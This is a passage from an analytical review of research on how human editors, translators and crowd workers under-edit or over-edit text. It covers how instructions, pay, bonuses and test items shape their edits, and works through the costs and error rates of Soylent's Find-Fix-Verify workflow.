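Older counts show how much revisers in one office can differ. *Empirical studies of revision* (Mossop, 2007) describes how Peter Arthern, head of an English translation service in the European Communities, checked the work of his 12 revisers in the 1980s. He took 200 decisions by each reviser, counting both changes and failures to change. The worst reviser left 108 errors and made 83 good corrections and nine unnecessary changes. The best left three errors and made 179 good corrections and 18 unnecessary changes.

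The best reviser made twice as many unnecessary changes as the worst, but also about twice as many changes altogether, so unnecessary changes made up nearly the same share of each reviser's changes (9% and 10%). The worst reviser stood out for under-editing. Arthern's own score gave a serious error full weight, a minor error half and an unnecessary change a third, because an unnecessary change wastes time without harming the text.

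In another study that Mossop reviews, Alexander Künzli recorded ten professional translators thinking aloud as they revised a legal text. An evaluator judged that four of the ten had made the draft worse. Only three made more justified changes than unnecessary changes, new errors and missed corrections combined. Some translators said they should not make unnecessary changes even as they made them, which suggests that unclear instructions are not the only cause of over-editing. Tiredness also played a part, since those who revised the legal text first improved it and those who revised it last made it worse.

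How much revisers miss also depends on what they can see. Mossop reports an experiment by Louise Brunette and colleagues in which professional translators revised the same French translations twice, first comparing them with the English originals and then, a few days later, without comparing them. Without the comparison they missed 890 needed corrections, made only 81 and introduced 89 new errors. With it they missed 727 but introduced 113 new errors. A Turker who proofreads one paragraph of an essay is in a similar position to a translator working without the original, because the Turker can't look up what the author intended.

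### Students who correct machine translation

Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, examined edits word by word. Five Finnish translation students corrected a machine translation of a 385-word page from the BBC's website. They were told to keep as much of the machine's wording as possible and to change it only where the meaning or grammar was wrong. The researchers then judged whether each edited word was correct and whether the change was necessary.

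This double judgment is useful because precision alone does not distinguish between a harmless synonym, a failed correction and a new error. The students edited 679 words. Of these edits, 271 (40%) were unnecessary, and 36 of those introduced an error. In another 20 cases, the student correctly noticed a problem but failed to fix it. The students also left unchanged 36 words that needed correcting, about 8% of all the words that needed a change, or 13% with the failed corrections included.

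Two of the five students erred in opposite directions. Student B edited the most words, 169, and 17 of those edits were both unnecessary and wrong. Student E edited only 89 words and had the highest share of edits that were both correct and necessary, at 64%, but also accounted for more than half of all missed corrections. The edit distance was about 50% of the text's length for B and 26% for E. This simple measure identified the two extremes here because all five students had started from the same text and the other three clustered around 40%.

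Koponen and Salmi also cite Giselle de Almeida's thesis on correcting machine translations into two Romance languages. Depending on the language, the editors failed to make an essential change in 11% to 15% of the cases she analyzed and made a merely preferential change in 16% to 25%. They introduced new errors in about 5%.

### Reverted edits on Wikipedia

Bernstein and colleagues compared their Eager Beavers to Wikipedia's volunteers, who often make well-meant edits that other editors undo. According to Wikipedia's Growth Team features page, other editors revert about 28% of newcomers' edits on the English Wikipedia. As of December 2021, the rate was about 13% for 10,739 edits newcomers had made through a feature that suggests small tasks, such as copyediting a page or adding links.

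The 28% happens to be close to the 30% in the 30% rule, but it measures something else. Some of the reverted edits are vandalism, which fits neither the Lazy Turker nor the Eager Beaver pattern. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) mentions a single program that removes more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month.

The revert rate also depends partly on how strict the reverting editors are. Halfaker and colleagues found that Wikipedia's editors came to reject a larger share of well-meaning newcomers' contributions during the site's years of rapid growth, although the quality of the newcomers had not declined much.

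If these revert rates measure either fault, it is over-editing. They hardly capture under-editing, because a volunteer who fixes one comma in a paragraph with ten errors has improved the article, and nobody has a reason to undo the edit. The gap between 13% and 28% may arise because small, well-defined tasks prevent bad edits, or because the newcomers who chose to take a suggestion were more careful to begin with.

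### Which figures can be compared

We can calculate both rates on roughly the same basis from four results, with under-editing as a share of the corrections needed and over-editing as a share of the changes made.

| Source | Editors | Needed corrections missed | Changes that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prieto Ramos and Guzmán | 44 institutional translators | 37% | 49% |
| Koponen and Salmi | 5 translation students | 8% | 40% |
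| Arthern's best result, in Mossop | 1 staff reviser | 2% | 9% |
| Arthern's worst result, in Mossop | 1 staff reviser | 57% | 10% |

The safest comparisons are between people who edited the same text under the same instructions, such as students B and E, or the revisers in first and last place. Comparisons down the columns are much weaker. The students missed 8% of errors and the institutional translators missed 37%, but this doesn't show that the students were better. They were correcting machine output with many obvious faults, while most of the 12 errors the translators had to find required some knowledge of law.

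The share of unnecessary changes also depends on how many errors the text had. If an editor fixes every error and also makes ten needless changes, the share is 50% for a text with ten errors but only 20% for one with 40. A requester who sends out nearly clean text should therefore expect a high share even from an editor who makes few needless changes.

The unit of counting can matter even more. Koponen and Salmi found that 9% of edited words were wrong, which looks far better than Soylent's rate of 29% ungrammatical shortenings. But a suggestion often changes several words. If each of five changed words has a 9% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that the suggestion contains at least one error is about 38%. The gap between the students and the Turkers could be real, or it could come entirely from counting words in one study and shortenings in the other.

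The table leaves out Soylent's figures and the F1 scores of Pavlick and colleagues because neither separates under-editing from over-editing. Comparing Soylent's 30% with the translators' 49% would be particularly misleading, because most of the translators' unnecessary changes were in good Spanish and would have passed a grammar test.

The rates of over-editing and under-editing among Turkers remain unknown. Over-editing is probably not rare, since in the two recent studies at least 40% of the changes were unnecessary, even though the editors were trained and told to correct only errors. The rate of under-editing is harder to guess. Even the translators who took the task seriously missed more than a third of the errors, and Turkers have less time, less training and less to lose by stopping early.

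## How instructions, checks and pay change the edits

A requester who keeps getting bad edits can change the task before looking for better workers or a more elaborate workflow. The usual options are to add a question with a checkable answer, reword the request, change how workers are paid, or tell them how well they are doing. Researchers have tested all of these, but mostly on rating articles, spotting typos or labeling images, where workers have little chance to over-edit. They also checked for missing work far more often than for unwanted work.

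### Questions with checkable answers

In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) asked Turkers to rate 14 Wikipedia articles for qualities such as accuracy, neutrality and structure, paying five cents per rating. Workers also had to write what improvements the article needed, mainly to show that they had read it carefully. The researchers compared the ratings with those of Wikipedia administrators, who are experienced volunteers.

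Nearly half of the 210 comments were useless. Some workers wrote "None" or "well written", and others pasted the same suggestion under every article. In a second experiment, the researchers used the same articles and fee but added four questions before the rating. Workers had to enter the number of references, images and sections in the article and give four to six keywords that summarized it.

| | Comment only | Checkable questions first |
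|---|---|---|
| Invalid comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Ratings finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The aim was to make faking a believable answer take as much work as answering honestly. In the effort model, this removes the low-effort option that might still pass. Kittur and colleagues add that such questions serve as a warning to workers that somebody will look at their answers.

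The fall from 48.6% to 2.5% probably overstates the effect. The researchers asked for improvements in the first comment box and for the reasons behind the rating in the second. A worker who thought an article was good had nothing to put in the first box, so "None" may sometimes have been an honest answer. The researchers also didn't assign workers to the two versions at random. In the first experiment, they flagged 123 answers as suspect because of the comment or the time taken, and eight workers gave 90 of them. Those eight may not have taken part in the second experiment.

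Their absence couldn't explain the whole improvement, though. In the first experiment, the other workers gave at most 120 answers, and 33 of those, more than a quarter, were suspect. In the second, at most 25 of 277 answers (9%) were suspect. The better match with the administrators is less certain, because with only 14 articles a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

At five cents a rating, a worker taking the median time earned $2.00 an hour in the first experiment and about 73 cents an hour in the second. Workers also did fewer ratings each in the second experiment, 2.2 on average compared with 3.6 in the first.

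Bernstein and colleagues cite this experiment as a way to deal with Lazy Turkers. A requester could ask a proofreader to summarize the paragraph in a few keywords before editing it. That might get the worker to read beyond "comradeship" to the end of the Steinbeck paragraph, but a person can summarize a paragraph without noticing that "is must be present" is wrong. A question about the error itself would work better, but the requester would have to proofread the paragraph to write it.

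Asking workers a question with a checkable answer doesn't stop them from over-editing. It might reduce over-editing a little if workers make unnecessary edits to prove they did some work, since their answer already proves it. Kittur and colleagues' experiments can't show whether it does, because their workers had no text to edit.

### Floors without ceilings

In Soylent, each worker who looked for faults in a paragraph was asked to mark "at least one" phrase or sentence that needed editing. Workers who later voted on rewrites had similar quotas, which affected their votes.

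The quota requires each worker to mark at least one phrase but sets no maximum, so a Lazy Turker can mark just one and an Eager Beaver can mark every sentence. An honest worker whose paragraph needs no editing still has to mark something.

Soylent passed on any passage that at least 20% of the workers had marked, or two out of ten. Suppose a paragraph has five sentences, all of them fine, and ten workers each meet the quota by marking one whole sentence. At least two of them must mark the same sentence, so at least one good sentence will be sent for rewriting. If the workers choose at random, the average is about three. Real workers also mark phrases and don't choose at random, but the quota still suits error-filled text better than clean text. Even in error-filled text, ten workers who each mark the minimum can agree on no more than five passages.

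A low minimum standard can also reduce effort. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed some proofreaders the fee for finding just one of the 20 planted typos, those workers found 1.5 fewer on average than workers who were given no standard. The guarantee made no detectable difference when the researchers also offered a bonus for finding 75% of the typos that other workers found, perhaps because the bonus gave workers a higher goal.

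The form of a bonus target also matters. Ho and colleagues offered one group $1 for finding at least five typos and another group $1 for finding at least 25% of the typos that other workers found. There were only 20 typos, so the second target could never be higher than five. Workers with the percentage target found an average of 1.9 more typos than those with the five-typo target. They also found 1.1 more than workers offered no bonus, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. By subtraction, workers with the five-typo target found about 0.8 fewer than those offered no bonus.

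The five-typo group didn't stop reading earlier than the percentage group, judging by where in the article they found typos. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers with the percentage target, who didn't know the total, may have thought they needed to find more than five. If so, they did more work because they were unsure how many typos were enough. Leaving workers unsure is a doubtful recommendation for editing, because a worker who doesn't know what will pass can also add needless synonyms.

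### Minimal edits or fluent prose

A requester can instead describe how far an edit should go. Researchers in grammar correction distinguish minimal edits, which change only what the grammar requires, from fluency edits, which change anything that sounds unnatural to a native speaker. In the Steinbeck essay, a minimal editor would change "is must be present" to "it must be present" but might leave "sections during this story", which a fluency editor would also rewrite.

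Research on grammatical error correction long relied on collections of sentences in which annotators had corrected and labeled specific errors. In *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction*, Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues looked at minimal and fluency edits by both experts and crowd workers and argued that fluency was the better goal. They found that labeling errors constrained the annotators unnaturally and led to sentences that native speakers didn't find acceptable. Rankings of correction programs based on those sentences also disagreed with human judgments. An author who asks for minimal edits may therefore get back a text that is correct but unnatural.

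Which edits count as faults also depends on the instruction. In a paragraph with five grammar errors and seven clumsy phrases, one worker might correct only the errors, while another changes all 12 passages. The second worker has over-edited if the instruction was only to correct grammar.

| | Asked for minimal edits | Asked for fluent prose |
|---|---|---|
| Worker who makes 5 changes | Misses nothing | Misses 7 of 12 (58%) |
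| Worker who makes 12 changes | 7 of 12 unneeded (58%) | None unneeded |

Each worker behaves the same way in every column. A requester who doesn't specify the scope of the edits leaves both workers to guess, and will be disappointed with one of them whichever result they wanted.

Editors don't always follow clear instructions. Prieto Ramos and Guzmán's translators and Koponen and Salmi's students all had restrictive instructions, yet at least 40% of each group's changes were unnecessary. Neither study had a comparison group with looser instructions, so the restrictions might still have reduced unnecessary changes. An instruction to make only necessary changes at least gives the requester a fair reason to reject the others.

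Crowd workers can follow the broader instruction if the requester selects them carefully. In *JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017), four Turkers in the United States corrected each of about 1,500 sentences by learners of English, making fluency edits as well as minimal ones where needed. Candidates first had to edit five sentences, which the researchers read themselves. According to Grammarly's *Paving the Way for Human-Level Sentence Corrections*, about a hundred people passed and the researchers chose fifty. They must have read at least 500 trial sentences to get roughly 6,000 edited ones. That much screening is reasonable for a large project, but not for an author with one paragraph to fix.

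The earlier standard test set had minimal edits by two English instructors. Comparing it with JFLEG wouldn't isolate the effect of the instruction, because the editors and the learners were both different. The older sentences came from university students in Singapore who had good English, while JFLEG's writers ranged from weak to strong.

### Two requirements and missing context

Workers may also miss an instruction because they stop reading. In the trial of Soylent's Human Macro, misunderstandings typically arose when a request had two requirements. One task called for a picture and proof of its license, and Bernstein and colleagues report that workers read only far enough to learn that they needed a picture. Authors who got what they wanted had signaled the license requirement in the request's title.

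Moving a requirement into the title costs nothing and directly addresses this kind of under-editing, but the trial was so small that the evidence is thin. The title may also have changed who did the work, because workers could see it before accepting the task, and those who didn't want to check licenses could skip it. A title also has room for only one or two requirements.

The Human Macro's form also prompted authors to give an example of the text before and after the edit, and showed them a preview of what workers would see. An example can limit both under-editing and over-editing, since it shows how much to change and what to leave alone. Previews may help less. Manam and Quinn describe an earlier system, Fantasktic, which offered requesters a guided form for writing instructions, a preview and an automatic tutorial for workers. The guided form improved the answers significantly, while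 the preview and the tutorial had no effect.

Manam and Quinn's system, WingIt, lets workers clarify the instructions. A worker who finds something unclear asks a question and proposes an answer, and the requester only has to confirm or correct it. Workers earned ten cents if the guess was right and five if it was wrong. In one version, they could keep working from their guess while they waited for a reply. The worker with the ten adjectives might have asked, "Do you want one new wording or several?" and saved the author nine deletions. But Manam and Quinn tested the system on looking up facts, such as a film's release date, where a short answer usually removes the doubt, whereas an author may not be able to say in one line how a paragraph should sound.

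*Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks* (Salehi, Teevan and colleagues, 2017) compared short, structured tasks that let a requester tell crowd writers what a text was for and what was wrong with it, taking the requester's effort into account. According to 1Cademy's summary, *Study 1 (Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks)*, the study started from 66 mediocre paragraphs and tried five ways of collecting context. Context helped most when the text was poor or average. When the text was already good, a limited amount of communication could make things worse. One possible reason is that a worker who receives a single comment on a good paragraph feels obliged to change something, which would be over-editing prompted by the requester.

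1Cademy's *Practical implications (Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks)* reports that naming the main problem was the most useful thing a requester could do for a weak paragraph. Requesters who could comment freely often made small corrections instead and never mentioned the main problem. They behaved much like the worker who corrected "comradeship", even though the text was their own and nobody was paying them by the task.

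### Higher fees and bonuses

Raising the fee may not reduce under-editing. In an influential experiment by Mason and Watts (2009), which Watts describes in the Penn Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*, workers put jumbled traffic-camera pictures back in order at one of three rates of pay, with a bonus for accuracy. Those on higher pay did more of the work, but pay had no measurable effect on their accuracy. Workers who were doing badly just handed in more bad work. Mason and Watts suspected an anchoring effect, in which workers judge what the job is worth by the fee on offer, so a higher fee doesn't feel generous.

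The results for proofreading were different. Ho and colleagues paid workers 50 cents to check an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 typos. They offered some workers, chosen at random, another $1 if they found at least 75% of the typos that others found. These workers found 1.3 more typos on average than workers with no bonus, but so did workers who got the extra dollar regardless of how many they found.

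Ho and colleagues argue that the conflict arises from what workers believe they must do to get paid. In most of the earlier experiments, the task was easy or the instructions gave workers some idea of how much was enough. The proofreaders didn't know how much was enough, so higher pay gave them a reason to do extra work to make sure they got it. Gratitude for an unexpected dollar could also explain the effect, but a later experiment counts against this. When workers had to spot differences between pictures, those who knew about the higher pay in advance did about as well as those who learned of it after accepting the task.

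The conditional bonus was much cheaper because many workers didn't earn it. The average payment was 97 cents with the conditional bonus, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the dollar. Each additional typo therefore cost about 36 cents with the conditional bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one.

A bonus has to be large enough for workers to notice. Adding five cents to the 50-cent fee made no difference, and across the sizes tested, workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar of bonus. A bonus that required finding every typo that others found also brought no clear gain, possibly because some workers gave up on it as hopeless. Nor did bonuses improve the transcription of handwriting, which most workers already did well, or of heavily accented speech, where more effort didn't seem to help.

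Lower pay may be less harmful than these results suggest, at least in a workflow with later checks. Bernstein and colleagues report from experience that paying less slowed the work without reducing its quality. They estimate that paying one cent per task would have cut the cost of shortening a paragraph from $1.41 to 30 cents. An author who can wait would save money, but at the expense of workers who were already earning very little.

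Ho and colleagues counted only the real typos that workers found, and paid workers a bonus that depended on matching other workers' finds. Someone who also listed ten correctly spelled words lost nothing, though few people would bother to do that in a spelling task. In free editing, a bonus for errors fixed, with no deduction for needless changes, would give workers a reason to change anything that might be an error.

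### Test items with feedback

Well-meaning workers may not know how much they miss. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tested whether telling them would help. The task was image annotation rather than editing: Turkers drew a box around every face in 140 photographs, each containing one to 14 faces.

The researchers scored each face by dividing the area shared by the worker's box and the correct box by the total area the two covered. A perfect match scored 100 and a missed face scored 0. As the number of faces rose, workers missed more of them and their average score fell. Editing a paragraph with many errors is similar, since the worker has to find and deal with every error.

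They then tried several standard remedies, keeping the average pay at about four cents a face.

| Method | What workers did or received | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One fee for up to 7 faces, a higher one for 8 to 14 | 73.7 |
| Variable pay | A fee set by the exact number of faces | 69.1 |
| Bonus afterward | Four cents at first, the rest for correctly marked faces | 59.5 |
| Splitting | Up to three faces that other workers had pointed out | 71.7 |
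| Iteration | Up to three faces added to the previous worker's boxes | 55.6 |
| Visible test images | Feedback on some images after submission | 75.5 |

Only the last method, visible test images, beat the baseline. Each test image was a gold-standard question. After submitting it, the worker learned it was a test and saw the correct boxes, the number of faces missed, the number of boxes that matched no face, and the accuracy of each remaining box. In the version in the table, roughly one in four images was a test, and workers with poor results were warned that they might lose access to future tasks.

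Hettiachchi and colleagues think the bonus failed because workers didn't want to do a lot of work for four cents and the promise of a bonus, even from a requester with a 99% approval rate. In the iterative version, some workers may have mistaken the task for a checking job and declared an image finished too soon. Splitting the work gave a score close to the baseline when workers had pointed out the faces, but only 67.5 when the researchers took the faces from the answer key. The paper doesn't explain this odd result.

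An improved version of the visible tests reached 79.3. It tested workers often at the start and less often later, showed them their running accuracy, paid bonuses for good work, and blocked workers who kept failing. Most of the gain came on the images with the most faces. Workers took no longer per image than in the baseline, so they didn't improve by slowing down.

Some of the improvement may have come from losing weak workers. Many people left after a few images when the tests were visible, as they did in Hata and colleagues' experiment with a strict threshold, and the improved version also excluded some workers. Because the tests also came with warnings or bonuses, the results don't show how much feedback would achieve without them. Continued testing may have helped, since quality held steady with regular tests but declined as workers went on when all the tests came at the start.

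The score averages over the real faces, so a box around a tree or an empty chair doesn't lower it, and this kind of over-editing goes unmeasured. The feedback did mention such boxes, which may have discouraged workers from drawing them, but the averages don't show whether it did.

A requester could build test paragraphs that mix planted errors with sentences an expert considers finished, then tell workers how many errors they missed and how many good sentences they changed. But there is no single right way to edit a sentence, so a worker who sees an expert's version may conclude that a good alternative was wrong, and learn to imitate the expert instead of improving the text. Test paragraphs also take time to prepare, and workers can warn one another about them.

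### Does curing one fault feed the other?

Checkable questions, large enough bonuses and visible tests can all reduce under-editing. Their effect on over-editing is unknown, because either the tasks left workers little room to over-edit or the researchers didn't count it. The most direct ways to limit over-editing are to state the scope of the edit and to tell workers what the author wants, but the evidence for these is weaker.

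Whether a remedy for one fault makes the other worse depends on how it works. Suppose a worker thinks a change has probability *p* of being needed. The requester pays *r* for a needed correction and deducts *d* for a needless change. Leaving aside the time it takes, the change is worth making when *pr* is greater than (1 − *p*)*d*, or

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

If the requester rewards corrections and never penalizes needless changes, *d* is zero and any change with the slightest chance of being needed is worth making. If the penalty equals the reward, the worker should make only changes that are more likely than not to be needed. Arthern counted an unnecessary change as a third of a serious error when he scored his revisers, in effect telling them to make any change with more than a 25% chance of being needed.

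A hypothetical worker notices 20 places that might need a change. Five are 90% likely to be real errors, five are 40% likely and ten are 10% likely, so the text should contain 7.5 errors on average. The table gives the expected results for a worker who judges these odds correctly.

| Deduction for a needless change | Changes made | Needed | Needless | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
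| A third of the reward | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Equal to the reward | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Here the requester can reduce one fault only by accepting more of the other. By contrast, getting a careless worker to read the whole text instead of half of it about doubles both the real errors found and the needless changes made, so the share of changes that are needless stays the same. Arthern's best and worst revisers differed in roughly this way.

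Better information can reduce both under-editing and over-editing. Suppose the author's instructions make clear which two of the five 40% cases need changing. With the deduction equal to the reward, the worker makes seven changes, of which 6.5 are needed and 0.5 needless, and misses one error. That is as many real corrections as in the middle row of the table, with three fewer needless changes. A requester who can make only one improvement to an editing task should probably explain what the edit is for and show an example before raising the fee.

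## Separating finding, fixing and checking

Find-Fix-Verify tries to get good edits from workers as they are. Different workers mark passages, rewrite them and vote on the rewrites, so a worker who writes a change never decides whether the author should see it. Crowdsourcing researchers call a fixed sequence of tasks like this a workflow, and *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) adapts the technique to language models. Soylent's Shortn and Crowdproof used Find-Fix-Verify, while its Human Macro sent each worker the author's request as written.

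### One paragraph, three groups of workers

If an author sends the Steinbeck paragraph to Crowdproof, ten workers first read it in the Find stage. Each marks at least one phrase or sentence that needs editing, but changes nothing. A Lazy Turker may mark only "comradeship", but this does less harm than before because nine other people read the same paragraph. If two of them mark "is must be present", the phrase meets the 20% threshold and becomes a patch. An Eager Beaver who marks a good sentence will often be the only one to do so, and the program then ignores the mark.

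In the Fix stage, three to five workers see the whole paragraph with the patch highlighted, but can edit only the sentences that contain the patch. Bernstein and colleagues separated this stage from Find because they expected a Lazy Turker to pick the easiest error every time if given the choice. A worker whose patch is "is must be present" can't earn the fee by correcting "comradeship", which is in another sentence. The restriction also stops an Eager Beaver from reformatting the paragraph, though the worker could still add ten adjectives to the sentences that are open to editing.

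Splitting the stages also lets the program offer the author a menu of alternative rewrites, because everyone edits the same patch. If five people each edited the whole paragraph instead, the program couldn't match up the edits that dealt with the same problem.

In the Verify stage, three to five new workers vote on the rewrites, and nobody who wrote one for that paragraph may vote. The program shows the rewrites in random order and uses color and strikethrough to mark how each differs from the original, which makes fluent but needless changes much easier to notice. Crowdproof's voters choose the best rewrite because the program needs a default correction, while Shortn's voters flag the bad ones because its slider works better with many versions. This stage should catch the ten adjectives and slips such as *Of Mice*.

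### Two marks out of ten

Let *p* be the chance that any one worker marks a particular passage. If *n* workers decide independently and a passage needs two marks, its chance of reaching the Fix stage is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The two subtracted terms are the chances that no worker marks a passage and that exactly one does. Soylent aimed for ten workers but could move on with six if the stage took too long. Twenty percent of six is 1.2, so a passage still needed two marks, as it did with any number of workers from six to ten.

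| Chance that one worker marks the passage | 6 workers | 7 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| 10% | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| 30% | 58% | 67% | 85% |
| 50% | 89% | 94% | 99% |

With ten workers, Find is good at catching errors that at least a third of readers notice, but poor at catching subtle ones. Its results also depend heavily on how many workers take part. Shortn spent an average of 55 cents per paragraph on Find, at eight cents a worker, which implies about seven workers per paragraph. This is only an estimate, because the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. It lists 158 workers for a blog post that cost $4.57 to shorten, but paying that many workers even the lowest rate of four cents each would have cost $6.32.

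The table also applies to passages with nothing wrong. A sound phrase that one worker in ten dislikes has the same 26% chance of going forward as an error that one worker in ten notices. Requiring three marks out of ten would cut that chance to 7%, but it would also cut the chance for errors that 30% of workers notice from 85% to 62%.

Workers who mark everything are a bigger problem. Two of them among ten are enough to give every sentence the 20% agreement it needs, whatever the other eight do. If one worker in ten behaves like this, 26% of groups of ten will include at least two. For Shortn, each extra patch cost about 43 cents to rewrite and check, so sending all five sentences of a paragraph instead of two would add about $1.30. If both workers marked the paragraph as one long passage, the patch could be the whole paragraph, and the Fix workers could again edit any part of it. Limiting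 how much each worker may mark would prevent this without making it harder for real errors to reach 20%.

Tran-Thanh, Huynh and colleagues (2014) provide some evidence on false alarms in *BudgetFix*. They reran Soylent's workflow on Mechanical Turk with 97 sentences from children's stories, computer science textbooks and research papers, planting one spelling or grammar mistake in each sentence. Ten workers looked for the mistake, five rewrote each patch, and five voted on each distinct rewrite.

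The workflow used an average of 6.13 Fix tasks per sentence. At five tasks per patch, that is about 119 patches for 97 planted mistakes, so at least 22 patches were false alarms, unless workers found real errors that nobody had planted. There were 1.03 patches per sentence for the easiest group and 1.34 for the hardest. Workers apparently objected to correct wording more often when the prose was difficult.

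Tran-Thanh and colleagues criticize the 20% rule as ad hoc. In their version, the program forwards the passage with the most marks and any others with nearly as many. Fix workers can also say that a passage needs no correction. Bernstein and colleagues don't describe such an option, so a Soylent worker given a sound passage had good reason to change it anyway.

### Several attempts at each patch

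If 30% of rewrites are bad, as the 30% rule predicts, and workers err independently, all three rewrites of a patch will be bad 2.7% of the time (0.3³), and all five 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Bernstein and colleagues used this reasoning to choose three to five workers. In Crowdproof, 45% of raw rewrites were bad, which raises the chances to 9.1% with three workers and 1.8% with five.

Independence is a doubtful assumption here, because some patches are hard for everybody. Extra workers help much more with carelessness than with missing knowledge. None of the workers who saw "GUI" seem to have known what it meant, so asking five of them was not much better than asking one. If no worker can rewrite one patch in ten well, and workers get the others wrong 22% of the time, the overall rate of bad rewrites is still about 30%, but the chance that all five rewrites of a patch are bad is 10%, roughly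 40 times what it would be if errors were independent.

### What Crowdproof caught and fixed

Of the 49 errors in the five proofreading texts, Crowdproof caught 33 (67%) and fixed 29 (59%).

| Text | Errors | Caught | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that passed Word's grammar checker | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Text by a student with English as a second language | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Notes from a presentation | 14 | 8 | 8 |
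| Wikipedia article | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Draft research paper | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Of the 20 errors that remained after the workflow, 16 did not get past Find, so most of the remaining under-editing happened in the stage with the most readers. Seven of those 16 errors were in the student's text, and six were in the presentation notes.

The other four were each in a patch with another error, and Bernstein and colleagues blamed these on Lazy Turkers. The Find step had prevented workers from choosing the easiest error in the paragraph, but they could still choose the easiest one in the patch.

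Workers may not have noticed those four errors. The researchers counted an error as caught if it was anywhere inside a patch, so workers may have marked the passage because of the larger error beside it. The failure could also have happened in either Fix or Verify. If each of five workers had a 30% chance of also correcting the smaller error, at least one would do so 83% of the time, but the voters would still have to prefer that rewrite to the less complete ones.

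Asking Find workers to mark each error separately might help. Running Crowdproof again on its own output might also help, because the larger error next to the smaller one would be gone. Bernstein and colleagues tried repetition only with Shortn. They ran the blog post through it repeatedly until it was less than half its original length, and reported that it remained readable and kept its main content.

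The Soylent paper's conclusion gives a higher success rate for the system when combined with automatic checking: "finding and correcting 82% of grammar errors". The 82% is the 40 errors that either the workers or Word's grammar checker flagged. Word flagged seven that the workers had missed, but the paper doesn't report how many errors Word corrected. The workers fixed 59% of the errors.

Tran-Thanh and colleagues' run did much better, correcting 86 of the 97 sentences (89%). But each of their sentences had one planted mistake, so no two known errors could share a patch. It is also easier for ten readers to find one error in a sentence than many in a paragraph.

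The Verify stage seems to have worked well in Crowdproof. Of the distinct corrections, 45% were ungrammatical, so picking one at random would have produced a grammatical correction 55% of the time. With voting, Crowdproof fixed 88% of the errors it had caught. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that workers are much better at verifying text than at writing it. That may be true, but Crowdproof might have done nearly as well by choosing the correction that the most Fix workers submitted, since good corrections of a simple error tend to be identical.

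### What Shortn's voters removed

The results for Shortn's vote are less impressive. The table shows what it did to the 126 suggested shortenings.

| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Total | Share ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the vote | 89 | 37 | 126 | 29% |
| Removed | 15 | 19 | 34 | 56% |
| Kept | 74 | 18 | 92 | 20% |

The voters removed about half of the bad rewrites and a sixth of the good ones. One in five rewrites that an author might see was still ungrammatical.

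The vote kept 18 bad rewrites and removed 15 good ones, a total of 33 wrong decisions. Accepting every rewrite would have led to 37, so by that measure the vote hardly helped. However, the two kinds of mistake aren't equally serious for the author. Losing a good rewrite matters little when another one is available, whereas a bad rewrite can end up in the document.

Bernstein and colleagues give the vote's error rate as 33/137, or 26.1%, but 33/137 is 24.1%. The 137 is probably a misprint for 126, the number of suggestions, since 33/126 is 26.2%. The revised paper that Kittur introduced also has 137.

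Word's grammar checker, which cost nothing extra, caught 13 of the 37 ungrammatical rewrites. Together, Word and the voters caught 24, which would still have left an author with 13. These results suggest running the automatic check first and paying people to look for what it misses.

The instructions may have caused some of the voters' mistakes. Each voter had to mark at least one rewrite as having significant errors of spelling, grammar or style, and at least one as significantly changing the meaning, even if all the rewrites were good.

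Suppose five voters see three good rewrites, and each meets the quota for errors by flagging one at random. Each rewrite then has a 21% chance of getting three or more votes, which is enough to remove it. The chance is 50% with two rewrites and 6% with five. Shortn's sets of rewrites were probably small. The texts had 24 paragraphs with an average of two patches each, which works out to between two and three rewrites per patch.

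When one of the rewrites is bad, voters can meet the quota without rejecting a good one. If 29% of rewrites are bad and each patch has three rewrites, a good rewrite will appear with two other good ones about half the time. The quota for errors would then remove about 11% of good rewrites even if voters never misjudged one. The actual figure was 17%, so the quota could explain most of the false rejections.

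Another possible explanation is that some of the 15 grammatical rewrites changed the author's meaning, and the voters were right to reject them. The voters were judging meaning as well as grammar, while the researchers' count covers only grammar. The paper doesn't say how many of the 15 changed the meaning. Giving half of the voters a "none of these" option would have shown how much the quota mattered.

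### Money and delay

Shortn spent an average of $1.41 per paragraph: 55 cents on finding two patches, 48 cents on rewriting them and 38 cents on voting. Crowdproof cost $3.40 per paragraph because its texts had more errors and so produced more patches. Its five texts cost $17.22 in total, or about 59 cents for each error fixed. The author pays for every rewrite, including those voters reject and those the author never uses.

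Costs can grow quickly from one stage to the next. Tran-Thanh and colleagues point out that if ten Find workers produced five patches, Soylent would request 25 rewrites, and if those were all different, their version of the vote would need 125 more tasks. In practice, they averaged only 10 Find, 6.13 Fix and 7.63 Verify tasks, at $1.40 a sentence.

Their own version, BudgetFix, saves money by dropping the weakest candidates as answers arrive and by skipping the vote when Fix workers propose only one correction. Of the 163 settings they tried, 124 had accuracy similar to Soylent's and saved 32% on average. However, they counted anything above about 81% as similar to Soylent's 89%. Settings that corrected exactly as many sentences as Soylent saved 16% on average.

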